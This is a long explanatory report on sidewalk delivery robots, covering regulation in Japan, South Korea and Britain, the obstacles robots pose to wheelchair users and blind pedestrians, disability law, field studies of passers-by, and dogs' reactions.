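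Under Japan's law, the vehicle can be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, and it cannot exceed 6 kilometres per hour. It must also have an emergency stop device and no sharp projections. The Starship robot in London's Science Museum collection would fit within the size limit, even with its flag up. According to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*, British robots usually travel at up to 4 miles (6.4 kilometres) per hour, so they would have to slow down slightly. Serve's newest model would be limited to a third of its top speed. On a narrow sidewalk, even a robot within the size limit could leave too little room for a wheelchair.

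In Japan, an operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, before putting a robot on the street. The notice gives the operator's identity, where the robot will run and where its controllers will work. The robot must display its notification number, so anyone it knocks over can write the number down and the police can use it to trace the company. Nobody at Sheffield's council could have traced an operator this way before the electoral manager walked into the scout hut.

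The robot must also yield when it would get in a pedestrian's way, so the pedestrian has priority on a narrow path. Pennsylvania's law does not specify who has priority there.

In Japan, police officers can stop or move a robot that is causing danger, and the commission can demand reports from the operator, inspect its premises and issue instructions after a breach. Britain has no national law on these robots, so an officer in Bristol who found one blocking a crossing would first have to decide whether it legally counted as a carriage.

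Japan's system gives residents less say than San Francisco's. Operators have to notify the authority but don't need its permission, and people who live along a route get no hearing or vote. The legislature consented for them when it passed the act, relying on limits that keep the robots small and slow. In return, bystanders get a fixed set of duties that operators must meet in every town, and an authority that already knows who the operator is.

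South Korea added compulsory insurance. Changes to two laws in late 2023 let certified outdoor robots use sidewalks as pedestrians do. Before that, robots such as those in the Seoul study ran under temporary exemptions. A certified robot can weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, a much higher speed than Japan allows. It must first pass safety tests on 16 points, and its operator must carry insurance for injury or damage to other people. In Britain that cover depends on the company. Starship told openDemocracy that it insures its whole fleet and accepts full responsibility, according to a Taiwanese summary of Warnes's investigation, 商傳媒's *矽谷科技遊說英國政府成功 擬開放送貨機器人上人行道引爭議* (2026). A bystander hit by a less careful operator's robot would have no such assurance. A British trial could fix that at little cost by requiring operators to show proof of insurance before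 they take part.

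## Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

On October 21, 2019, the University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of Starship's delivery robots less than two hours after a student complained about one on Twitter. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering who uses a power wheelchair, had been crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, when a robot blocked the curb ramp she needed on the far side. In an essay excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she wrote that the robot stayed there as the walk signal ended, and that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She got out by forcing her chair up the curb beside the ramp. The jolt hurt, and the chair could have got stuck halfway, according to a passage quoted by the disability rights lawyer Girma (2020).

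Starship first apologized. Its spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, said that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error at that intersection had put this one in the wrong place, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). After watching the robot's video, the company sent a second statement without the apology. In The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*, Harris-Burland said the video showed Ackerman travelling "past the robot without stopping". Ackerman replied that she had reached the sidewalk partly by using the sloped side of the curb, and that by "trapped" she meant the robot had forced her off her path.

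These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. A wheelchair user can keep moving and still have to leave the road in the wrong place, and Starship did not deny that its robot was on the ramp. The mapping error is a weaker explanation than it first seemed, because other people had similar trouble. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, could not get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk that same day. Martines (2019) reports in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* that Alisa Grishman, the founder of a local access group, once waited behind a robot on a curb ramp for three light cycles.

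Testing resumed that Friday. Moss reported in *Food robot testing has resumed* that Starship had remapped the crossing to leave more room, was reviewing others on campus, and had brought back human supervision. The robots had been running on their own for only a few days before Ackerman met one. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the university told people to email further feedback directly to Starship. This left the company in charge of complaints about its own robots, and Harris-Burland did not answer when Martines asked how many it had received.

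Pittsburgh had tried to prevent this kind of problem. Before issuing permits, the city made Starship meet a local accessibility programme and a neighbourhood group because officials were worried about wheelchair users and blind people. Starship had also run tests with British disability charities. Consultation probably made the company quicker to respond, but nobody seems to have checked where the robots stopped at each crossing before they ran unattended. In her essay, excerpted in Kalbag's *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman argued that it should not be up to bystanders to get a design changed.

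### How much room a robot leaves

The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, sets minimum dimensions for sidewalks in its *Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines*. A pedestrian route must have a continuous clear width of at least 48 inches (122 centimetres), not counting the curb. Where the route is narrower than 60 inches, it must have a passing space of 60 by 60 inches at least every 200 feet (61 metres) so that two wheelchair users can pass each other. A curb ramp must be at least 48 inches wide, not counting its sloping sides.

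The older federal standards, issued in 2010 under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), require only 36 inches of clear width, according to training slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA, 2023). That is a reasonable minimum for the gap a wheelchair user needs beside a robot.

The Starship robot in the Science Museum Group's collection is 22.4 inches wide. An older Serve model is about 26 inches wide, according to *Postmates Serve*, an entry in an online catalogue of dimensions. Subtracting those widths gives the space that remains for everyone else:

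| Clear width of sidewalk | Starship robot at the edge | Starship robot in the middle | Older Serve robot at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 inches | 25.6 inches | 12.8 inches each side | 22 inches |
| 60 inches | 37.6 inches | 18.8 inches each side | 34 inches |
| 72 inches | 49.6 inches | 24.8 inches each side | 46 inches |

Suppose a wheelchair user meets the Starship robot on a 48-inch sidewalk between a wall and a busy road. Even if the robot keeps right against the wall, the gap is more than ten inches too narrow for the wheelchair. The robot's standard safe response is to stop, but that doesn't help here, so one of them has to back up. If the robot backs up, the nearest passing space behind it could be 200 feet away, which would take about 37 seconds at its normal speed of 6 kilometres per hour. A better rule would make the robot wait until the whole narrow stretch is clear before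 entering, as drivers do on a single-track road. The robot would need sensors that reach that far, or it would have to avoid such streets.

Even a passing space is not always wide enough. In a 60-inch space, the Starship robot leaves just enough room for a wheelchair, while the older Serve model leaves two inches too little. In practice, robots also keep some distance from walls, which makes all these gaps smaller.

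The same arithmetic explains what happened on Forbes Avenue. A robot anywhere on a 48-inch ramp leaves at most 25.6 inches free, which pushes a wheelchair onto the sloping side or the curb. To stay clear, a robot would have to wait behind both the ramp and the flat landing at the top. For a six-inch curb, a ramp at the steepest slope the guidelines normally allow (1 in 12) is six feet long, and the landing adds another four, so the robot would wait about ten feet from the road. It can cover that distance in roughly two seconds. On a spacious corner, this would be little inconvenience to the operator. On a cramped one, the robot would block the sidewalk behind the ramp, and Ackerman doubted that there was any good place for it to wait. If there isn't, the operator should choose another crossing.

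Many sidewalks do not meet these minimums even without robots on them. Baltimore's 2016 assessment found that 64% of its sidewalks were too narrow, uneven or obstructed, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Why City Sidewalks Still Miss the ADA Mark* (2021). An operator cannot assume that a sidewalk is 48 inches wide just because the guidelines call for it.

### The collision in West Hollywood

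A moving robot can obstruct people even where there is room to pass. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a sidewalk in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. The robot then braked suddenly, and his scooter hit it. Chaney, who filmed the encounter, said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) that the robot's movements "seemed really intentional" and blocked him wherever he went, and that his scooter had been malfunctioning since the collision.

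Serve agreed with much of this. The company said the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead made the robot get in the way. The robot then sensed a person close by and stopped, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. In a statement to Inside Edition for *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), the company said the robot had come to a full stop "after attempting to cede the right of way".

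The robot and Chaney may have kept adjusting to each other, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. People usually resolve this with a glance or a word, but the robot stopped in front of Chaney's scooter while he was speeding up to pass. At 4 miles per hour, a scooter covers about 1.8 metres in the second its rider might need to react, so a sudden stop within that distance is a hazard to the rider. A robot that has changed direction twice for the same person should probably pick a side early, slow down gradually and stay on that side.

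Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some commenters accused him of staging the collision to win money, which he denied, and he received death threats. Han and colleagues recount that people accused Ackerman of whining after her complaint in 2019. Such abuse could easily discourage other disabled people from reporting incidents, so a small number of complaints is not good evidence that robots rarely get in their way.

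Chaney had his own footage, which put him in a stronger position than Ackerman, who had to dispute a company's description of its own video. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and the company pledged to do so, according to *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a short summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. Such a council would be more useful if it could see the company's records of collisions and blocked ramps.

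### What people with mobility disabilities expect

Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities for their 2024 study. Twelve used wheelchairs, one used canes and two had difficulty walking. The researchers showed them videos and pictures of robots that varied in size, speed, number and how they approached people, then asked how they would react. They also interviewed eight people who design or study robots, and held four workshops that each paired a disabled participant with a roboticist.

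All 15 participants worried about losing sidewalk space if robots did not move aside, and about competing with them for curb ramps. Several said they would back up or leave the sidewalk to let a robot pass, and some would go onto grass or uneven ground. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and another feared being unable to get back onto the sidewalk. Fourteen disliked a picture of several robots together. The picture showed gaps between the robots, but two participants hesitated because they could not judge whether the gaps were wide enough or what the robots would do next.

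Participants disagreed about the best design. Large robots looked more frightening and took up more room, but a wheelchair user might not notice a small one in time. A robot that stops to let someone pass may stop where a wheelchair needs to go, and changing direction in a manual chair takes effort. Several people wanted to be able to tell a robot to leave the sidewalk, by voice or with a button, but a button on a low robot would be out of reach for some of the people who need it.

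The interviews and workshops took place over video calls, so the findings describe what people expect rather than what they did on the street. No interviewee with a disability was older than 52, which leaves out many people who use walkers and scooters. But these fears are plausible, since Ackerman, Tomko and Grishman had already described robots blocking ramps and sidewalks. The study is more useful for choosing which situations to test than for estimating how often they occur.

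The roboticists helped explain why companies miss such problems. One engineer said their company ranked features by impact and effort. If impact means the number of people affected, a feature for wheelchair users will usually rank low. A product manager said start-ups either did not know about accessibility requirements or feared running out of money before they finished a first robot. At least two of the four industry participants worked on home or cleaning robots, so their remarks may not apply fully to delivery companies. Still, the incentives would be much the same for a company running a sidewalk fleet. A city can change them by making access a condition of the permit. One researcher in the study suggested workable conditions, such as capping the number of robots on one street and requiring robots to replan when someone approaches a curb ramp.

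### Blind pedestrians, canes and guide dogs

A person who cannot see a robot has to find it by sound, with a cane or through a guide dog. Bhat and Zhao interviewed people with visual impairments about service robots, including delivery robots and drones, for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022). Participants worried more about drones, which a white cane cannot detect. A cane can detect a delivery robot only by touching it, and the next sweep may miss the robot if it has moved. MacGregor and Young, in Policy Options, list tripping and damaged canes among the risks.

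One participant in the 2022 study, Rose, had only heard of stalemates between guide dogs and Amazon's robots, in which neither would move over. But Girma, who is deafblind, experienced something similar when she tried out a delivery robot with her guide dog, Mylo. The robot stopped about a foot from Mylo and stayed there, and Mylo sat down. It makes sense for each to wait for the other to move, but this leaves the handler standing on the sidewalk without knowing what is in the way.

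Starship and the British charity Guide Dogs ran a pilot on encounters between guide dogs and delivery robots. A dog went out with its owner or trainer on an ordinary errand and met a robot along the way, according to Houser (2019). Verdict reported that the dogs treated the robots much like any other street obstacle. This is mildly reassuring about the dogs, but it does not resolve the difficulty for their handlers. A guide dog can lead someone around a litter bin because the bin stays put, whereas a robot may move. The charity called the work an initial study, and further tests were planned. There were almost 23,000 working guide dogs worldwide at the end of 2021, according to *Canes, Canines, and Choice*, and many more blind people travel with a cane or no aid.

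Everyone whom Bhat and Zhao interviewed suggested that robots make a distinctive sound. This is sensible, since a quiet electric machine gives little warning. However, a participant in *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of how blind people would share control of a guide robot, said that an alert works when one or two people are nearby. In a busier place, people may not realise that it is meant for them. A blind pedestrian near several beeping robots would have the same difficulty, and the beeping could cover the traffic noise they need to hear to cross safely. For Girma, or anyone else with little hearing, a sound may not help. Robots therefore need to keep out of the way of people who have not noticed them, with sound as an extra.

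Robots that stop on curb ramps pose a particular risk to blind people. The Access Board's guidelines call for a strip of raised domes at the bottom of a ramp, at least 24 inches deep, which people can feel underfoot or with a cane before they step into the road. Starship's museum robot is about 27 inches long, so a robot that size can cover the full depth of the strip if it stops there. Pittsburgh residents raised this danger after Ackerman's complaint, according to Pittsburgh City Paper.

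Newer research with blind people tends to be about robots that would guide them. For example, *GuideNav* (Yang, Monon and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 26 guide dog handlers, four white cane users and nine guide dog trainers, and more than 15 hours of observed walks with guide dogs, to learn what a robot guide should do. This work is useful for designing guide robots, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a blind pedestrian meets somebody else's delivery robot. A city could fill part of the gap fairly cheaply by recruiting a similar group to meet working robots on a closed street, at ramps and narrow points, before it allows a fleet to operate.

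### Disabled people as customers

Starship argues that robots can help disabled people by bringing groceries and meals to their doorsteps. There seems to be demand for this. In the study by Han and colleagues, 80% of the participants with disabilities were interested in using delivery robots, although nearly all of them disliked the idea of meeting a group of robots. Both reactions are reasonable, because a person who uses the robots can also encounter them as a bystander.

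A delivery robot helps disabled customers only if they can get to it and take the food out. Tomko said she would appreciate the convenience of food delivery, but she could not reach down to a two-foot-high robot from her wheelchair. Someone who cannot manage the front steps would also have trouble, since the robot waits at the curb. An operator that says its robots benefit disabled customers should be able to say how many of them use the service and how they get the food out, or offer a courier at no extra charge for those who cannot.

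In one workshop, Adrianne, a power wheelchair user, and Michael, who runs a robotics start-up, designed a robot to fetch groceries from high shelves. Michael admitted that it would be slower than a human assistant, who could help her collect five items in about 20 minutes. Adrianne did not mind waiting three times as long, because she disliked having to ask people for help. Some disabled customers may prefer a delivery robot to a courier for the same reason.

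Robots could also help disabled people who never order deliveries. Participants in the 2024 study liked the idea of robots reporting potholes and blocked paths, and some would have preferred robots that cleared snow. Coco already sends such reports to the BlindSquare navigation app. The app would help blind users more if it also showed where the robots are.

### What disability law requires

The ADA bars American cities from excluding disabled people from public services, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act applies a similar rule to organizations that receive federal money. Lawyers have used both laws to challenge inaccessible sidewalks. In September 2025, four people with mobility disabilities filed a class action against Chicago over its sidewalks and curb ramps (Disability Rights Advocates, *Chicagoans with Mobility Disabilities Challenge City's Inaccessible Sidewalks in Class Action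 Lawsuit*, 2025). In February 2026, the city asked the court to dismiss the claims about its entire sidewalk network (Hoodline, *Wheelchair users say Chicago's broken sidewalks turn every trip*, 2026).

That case is about the condition of the sidewalks, but it could matter for robots. If plaintiffs can challenge a whole sidewalk network, they may also be able to challenge how a city runs its robot permits. If they have to prove their case ramp by ramp, it will be very hard to sue over a robot that leaves after two minutes.

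The Access Board's measurements do not settle the matter, because they become enforceable under the ADA only once federal departments adopt them as mandatory standards, as the Federal Register (2023) noted when it published them that August. They also deal mainly with how a city builds a sidewalk, and much less with what moves along it.

Lawsuits over tents on sidewalks are probably the closest comparison. In 2022, ten disabled residents of Portland, Oregon, sued the city for allowing camps on its sidewalks (Insurance Journal, 2022). The plaintiffs in *Hood v. City of Sacramento* made a similar claim about tents and debris (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Both groups argued that a city can break the law by failing to clear obstacles that other people put there. The argument is stronger for robots in one respect, because many cities explicitly permit them. But a robot usually moves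 on, while a tent can block a path for weeks, so a court might treat each robot blockage as too brief to count. Repeated blockages at the same ramp would make a better case, which is another reason for cities to keep records of them.

The ADA's requirements for operators are less clear. The act covers many private businesses that serve the public, but those provisions mostly protect people as customers. Tomko might have a claim if a company's service is unusable from a wheelchair. Ackerman was not trying to buy anything when she encountered the robot, and Starship did not own the ramp. A court could therefore easily reject the Coral Gables vice mayor's view that robots blocking a sidewalk violate the act.

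The lawsuits against robot companies in 2026 have been based on grounds other than disability law. An Arizona woman sued over injuries (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*), and the Chicago cases described in CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* are about biometric privacy. Disability law has had more influence through politics. For example, Toronto's accessibility committee cited a provincial act in support of a ban.

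Enforcement mostly depends on disabled people bringing cases themselves. Lafferty, who spoke for plaintiffs in a sidewalk case, told Streetsblog USA, "There are no ADA police." A lawsuit can take years, so it does little for someone stuck in the road now. Cities that control permits can act sooner. Their permits can require a minimum gap beside each robot, ban robots from waiting on ramps or landings and, as in West Hollywood, set penalties for breaches. A Florida city could be accused of tolerating obstructions that state law gives it little power to prevent.

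## Field studies of passers-by

Ackerman and Chaney made their encounters public by posting about them. Most people who encounter a delivery robot never report it, so researchers have to observe these encounters in person. Since 2021, several teams have done this on streets, plazas and campus paths.

*Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a city pilot of Kiwibot robots in Pittsburgh that began two years after Ackerman's complaint. The pilot ran no more than three robots at a time, each weighing 34 pounds (15 kilograms). The observers sat in cafés or walked along the route but never followed a robot, so that nobody would connect them with it.

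*Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) covers the campus of Northern Arizona University, where Starship's robots had been delivering meals since 2019. The team filmed ten sites with pole-mounted cameras over five days in autumn 2021 and surveyed 522 people the following spring. The video results also appeared in a journal article, *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*.

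Researchers first deployed the remotely steered trash barrels in New York at Astor Place in Manhattan in 2022. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes a second deployment at a Brooklyn plaza in 2023, which brought the total to 20 hours. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin walked beside commercial robots for the robots' whole working day. They also describe a 2024 study in which Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti combined field observation with video of commercial robots on public streets. The study recorded a wide range of reactions, many of them subtle. According to *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, it showed how the robots became part of everyday street life.

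| Study | Robots | Who controlled them | Observation | Encounters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Delivery robots, Pittsburgh | Kiwibot | 25 hours over 16 visits, 8 interviews | No total |
| Gehrke and colleagues | Delivery robots, Arizona campus | Starship | 187 hours of video | 201 |
| *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* | Trash barrels, Astor Place | Hidden researchers | 10 hours, 65 interviews | 274 |
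| Cheon and Shin | Delivery robots, Seoul | Two robot companies | One week at each of two sites | No total |

The two totals are not comparable. The New York study recorded about 27 encounters an hour and the Arizona study about one per hour of video, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The New York operators steered towards people and counted any response. The Arizona team counted only cases where a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds, and excluded any that people had started on purpose.

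### Who gives way

The Arizona team measured near misses by post-encroachment time (PET), a standard tool in road safety research. It is the gap between one party leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other party arriving there:

PET = t₂ − t₁

t₁ is the moment the first party leaves the spot and t₂ is the moment the second arrives. If a robot clears the spot and a student steps onto it 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Gehrke and colleagues called a gap of up to 1.5 seconds a dangerous conflict and one of up to 3 seconds a moderate conflict. They took these thresholds from earlier traffic research and concede that they are somewhat arbitrary. "Dangerous" here describes how close the two came, and a gap of 1.2 seconds behind a car is much more alarming than the same gap behind a robot moving at 4 miles per hour.

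Of the 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous by this measure and 66 were moderate. Twelve, all with pedestrians, had a PET of zero. These may not all have been collisions, because PET is also zero when part of a person's body is directly above the robot. On average, about four robots passed each site every 15 minutes. If every site supplied a similar amount of video, there were roughly 3,000 robot passes in total, or one dangerous conflict for every 75 passes.

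Pedestrians usually gave way by swerving, while the robots usually did so by stopping. Of the 169 pedestrians, 105 swerved, 56 did nothing and only three stopped. The study's totals imply that the robots stopped completely about 70 times and swerved fewer than 20 times.

In 28 of the dangerous conflicts, the robot reached the crossing point before the pedestrian, and in half of those the pedestrian took no action. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that some of these pedestrians had not noticed the robot, while others had judged that it would move out of their way in time. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, but researchers cannot distinguish between them using footage from a camera ten feet up.

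In a statistical model of all 201 encounters, the odds of a more severe conflict were about 5.8 times as high when the robot got there first (95% interval roughly 2.7 to 12.8). Meeting head-on about halved the odds, probably because people could see the robot coming. The researchers recommend routes that run along busy paths and cross them as rarely as possible.

In the survey, 71% of respondents said they had changed their path because of a robot, yet 61% felt comfortable sharing paths with robots as pedestrians, so people can evidently move aside without minding much. Only 28% of those who gave a view as cyclists were comfortable, while 32% were uncomfortable. But 96% of the sample were aged 18 to 24 and three-quarters had ordered from the robots, so the survey provides little evidence about older residents who have never used one.

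Kiwibot's robots in Pittsburgh also stopped near people and waited for them to move. A woman in a wheelchair who met one in a crosswalk gave it five out of five for safety because it had waited. In Seoul, where the robots rarely moved aside, Cheon and Shin noticed that the robots honked only at people, not at banners, parcels, dogs or other robots. They stopped and honked often in lunchtime crowds but ran smoothly at quieter hours.

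These results show a weakness in rules that only require robots to yield, such as the one in Coral Gables. An operator could argue that a robot complies by stopping in the middle of the path. A better rule would specify who has to change course, and a city should test compliance at the busiest hour.

### Hesitation and guesswork

According to *Robots Among Us*, a study of delivery robots in San José, pedestrians are unsure how a robot will move next because the eye contact and body language they use with one another do not work with it.

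In New York, people read meaning into the barrels' accidental movements and delays. When uneven paving made a barrel wobble, some took it as a "yes" to their question. One girl showed her trash to a barrel, looked inside, held the trash up again and pulled her arm back. She dropped it in only after her friend teased her, and when a technical delay kept the barrel from leaving, she asked it, "No?" Another passer-by saw one barrel bump the other to free it and wondered whether they were fighting.

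Such misunderstandings are harmless with a robotic trash can in a plaza, but they matter more at a crossing, where a delivery robot that has stopped to let someone pass may look exactly like one that has lost its connection.

People also guessed at what the robots were for. A painter had heard that they delivered mail for the post office. A construction worker said that one had gone up and down the street all day without making a delivery. Pittsburgh had held ten outreach events, and each robot carried a code on its lid that linked to the city's information page. But the observers never saw anyone scan the code, which would have required standing over the robot while it was stopped.

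The construction worker was probably right. Residents placed nine orders during the whole pilot, and Kiwibot generated about 1,400 simulated ones, in which a robot drove the route with no cargo. More than 99% of the trips therefore served no customer. The company ran the simulated trips to create more encounters with pedestrians, who had no way of knowing that the orders were simulated. This makes the case for treating the pilot as an experiment on passers-by unusually strong.

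Opinions also varied with the time of day. In Seoul, office workers going to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, while workers coming back patted it. People who spent all day on the street mostly took little notice of the robots, although a woman handing out flyers told one to "move along quickly". Interviews done only at noon could therefore produce quite different findings from interviews done only at two o'clock.

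### Blocked paths and children's play

Stopping for people is a sensible safety rule, but it also makes a robot easy to play with. Weinberg and colleagues watched a mother and four children meet a robot on a sidewalk. The robot stopped a foot or two away, and the family gathered around it. One child reached out to touch it, and it took the mother more than a minute to get them moving again.

On another day, two boys found a robot that had backed up against a wall, decided it was stuck or dead, and pushed and pulled it about two feet. They then ran to a second robot and blocked it until a Kiwibot employee stepped in. The robots' screens displayed eye shapes and polite phrases, which may have encouraged the boys to treat the robots as companions. Adults said in interviews that they liked the face. Removing it might reduce blockages but also make people less friendly toward the robots.

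The location made a large difference. In New York, Bu and colleagues temporarily moved their barrels to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby. The barrels disrupted people's usual ways of walking through, and the team received many complaints that the robots were dangerous. A good result on a wide plaza is therefore weak evidence that the robots would work well on a busy corner a few blocks away.

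The Arizona video suggests the same. The site with three path junctions had the most encounters with pedestrians, 55, of which 14 were dangerous. A path just under ten feet wide had the second most encounters, 29. It also had one of the highest counts of robots, so its width may not fully explain the number of encounters.

Some people were hostile. Pittsburgh's pilot logged 17 incidents involving outsiders. At least 13 were things people did to robots, including seven kicks, three robots flipped over or thrown into a dumpster, and three cases of vandalism. The log also includes a collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. At Astor Place, a man kept asking passers-by who was responsible for the barrel robots. When someone said they loved the robots, he pulled one to the ground.

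### Unpaid help for stuck robots

These studies give some support to Thomasen's argument that sidewalk robots depend on the labour of passers-by. In Pittsburgh a woman found a robot with its front wheel caught at the edge of the pavement. She studied it for about a minute, lifted it out, patted it and walked on smiling. A worker raised a vacuum hose lying across the sidewalk so a robot could drive under it. Others did not help, including a man who posed his dog beside a stuck robot for a photograph.

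Late in the pilot, Kiwibot's robots began signalling for help. One that had fallen into a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman on the phone freed it with her foot, and the screen changed to "THANK YOU", which she photographed. Weinberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which passers-by helped a stuck robot more often if it asked aloud and kept trying to move. Requests for help seem to work, though people may also take a siren as a warning to stay away.

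In a 2022 study in Estonia by Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, which the Pittsburgh paper summarises, many delivery robots got stuck in heavy snow over four days of observation. Some pedestrians freed them, but commenters on social media objected that people were giving delivery companies free labour.

Helping a robot can be called labour even if it only means nudging a box with one's foot, and even though several of the Pittsburgh helpers plainly enjoyed themselves. People hold doors for couriers too, but a courier can return the favour or at least explain what is needed. A company that programs its robots to plead for help is using people's kindness to solve an operating problem, and Weinberg and colleagues ask whether such appeals are manipulative. The doubt is stronger in Pittsburgh because nearly all the robots were empty. A shopper who watched one struggle with the vacuum hose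 said, "I bet someone is missing their delivery," but the robot was almost certainly not carrying one.

A stranger who helps a stuck robot is doing the operator a small favour if staff are close by, as Kiwibot's were and as one company's were at the busier Seoul site. But if the operator employs fewer staff because strangers usually step in, the public is subsidising the service. None of these studies counted rescues per trip, so they don't show which description better fits a large fleet. An operator could find out by logging how often a stuck robot got free before any employee reached it.

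Heavier robots are also harder for passers-by to help. Many adults can lift a 15-kilogram Kiwibot, but nobody should try to lift a robot near Pennsylvania's legal limit of 250 kilograms, so a robot that heavy should never ask passers-by to lift it.

### Funding, access and consent

Public or university money paid for much of this research. The National Science Foundation, a US federal agency, funded the Pittsburgh observers. The Department of Transportation funded the Arizona team with a $97,421 grant through a university centre. Tata Consulting Services, a Cornell Tech research hub and a German exchange fellowship supported the New York work.

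Operators had more influence through access. Pittsburgh's pilot belonged to a four-site programme, which Howell, Steckler and Larco describe in *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose* as a partnership with Kiwibot. The city let the researchers watch in exchange for help with data. Kiwibot ran the robots, many of the routes used wider or quieter sidewalks, and no robot went out in heavy rain or snow. Much of the Garfield neighbourhood was too difficult for the robots because its sidewalks were cracked, missing or obstructed. The researchers therefore watched the robots operate in favourable conditions.

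The New York team avoided that dependence by building its own robotic barrels. People steered them, with instructions not to accelerate towards anyone at close range, so the results show how the public reacts to a moving robot but not how well commercial software performs.

All of these teams wanted to observe natural behaviour, which is hard to do after asking people for consent. The ethics boards in Pittsburgh and New York waived consent for observation, but interviewees gave consent. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the operators could count as deception. If bystanders started talking to an operator, the operator was to say that the robots were part of a university study.

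Researchers can limit the data they keep about passers-by. Tong, Simoni and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses*, drove a small robot by hand on 101 trips around a Stockholm campus. Its computer worked out where pedestrians were and how they moved, and it stored no raw images. That would be enough to measure who swerves and by how much, but it would not capture a worried face or a remark to a friend, which the New York team needed.

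### Injuries, large fleets and people who stay away

The Pittsburgh observers saw no collisions or near collisions in 25 hours. Under the rule of three, a standard way to estimate the maximum rate of an event that was not observed, the true rate could still be as high as about one every eight hours. The café customer's collision happened when the observers were not watching. Arizona's 187 hours included many near misses, but estimating expected injuries from them would require injury records from the same paths. Crash tests can show what an impact does to a body, but not how often impacts occur.

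Small pilots are also a poor guide to large fleets. Nico Larco, one of the researchers behind the four-place programme, said that its pilots had seen no "real challenges between pedestrians and robots" and more curiosity than anything, according to Streetsblog's *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022). That seems too optimistic given Pittsburgh's log of kicks and collisions. He added, more plausibly, that a much larger fleet or a denser area might bring different problems.

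One reason is that robots can get in each other's way. Three robots on a street can meet in three different pairs, and 50 robots can meet in 1,225. A pilot with three robots could hardly have produced the cluster of Coco robots that blocked a Chicago sidewalk in August 2026.

People who avoid the robots are the hardest to study. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone using a wheelchair or cane, and cannot tell whether few such people used those streets or whether they had chosen another route. Some of the disabled people whom Han and colleagues interviewed expected to leave the sidewalk if a robot came. Bu and colleagues advise interviewers to approach people who quietly steer clear of a robot, but this method misses anyone who avoids the street entirely.

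Arizona's survey had the same gap, because its staff recruited people in the two student unions from which the robots set out.

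## Dogs, hedgehogs and other animals

Evidence on how dogs react to delivery robots is thin, because researchers have to rely on owners' accounts, online videos and a few chance observations. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on animals and machines such as self-driving cars, drones and robots. Only nine of those papers studied encounters directly. The mobile robots listed in the review are delivery robots, service robots and robot dogs. There seems to be no published study of how dogs react to patrol robots.

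### Dogs on the sidewalk

The largest study of dogs and delivery robots is an online survey by Väätäjä and colleagues of the owners of 212 dogs that had met robots during a grocery delivery pilot. Tran and colleagues report that 61% of the dogs were neutral at their first encounter, 8% avoided the robot and 9% were aggressive. Many of the about 36 dogs that reacted badly did not get used to the robots later. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (Zhang and Smith, 2026) reports that some owners began to avoid narrow sidewalks where robots often appeared. These findings rely on owners' interpretations of their dogs' behavior, and owners with a notable encounter to report may have been more likely to respond.

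Dogs reacted more negatively in online videos. In most of those that Tran and colleagues watched, dogs barked, retreated or froze when they met a delivery robot or a robot dog. But few people would film and upload a dog ignoring a robot, so the survey is probably the better guide to how common such reactions are.

Han and colleagues report that the Pittsburgh observers also saw dogs bark or lunge at delivery robots, causing a small scene on the sidewalk. In Chicago, the organiser of the petition against the robots told Jordan that he had received reports of collisions with pets, but he didn't say how many or give details of injuries. A lunging dog can also pull its owner over, and a robot's sensors may have trouble detecting a leash stretched across the path, but nobody appears to have measured either risk.

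Väätäjä and colleagues suspected that dogs disliked the robots' straight paths and sudden changes of movement. Dogs often treat a head-on approach as a threat and a curved one as a calming signal. Zhang and Smith tested whether a robot could use the same signal with an 11-month-old shepherd mix that was already wary of delivery robots. They drove a small wheeled platform past her, sometimes in a straight line and sometimes curving away once it came within 60 centimetres, the distance at which she had become alert to it.

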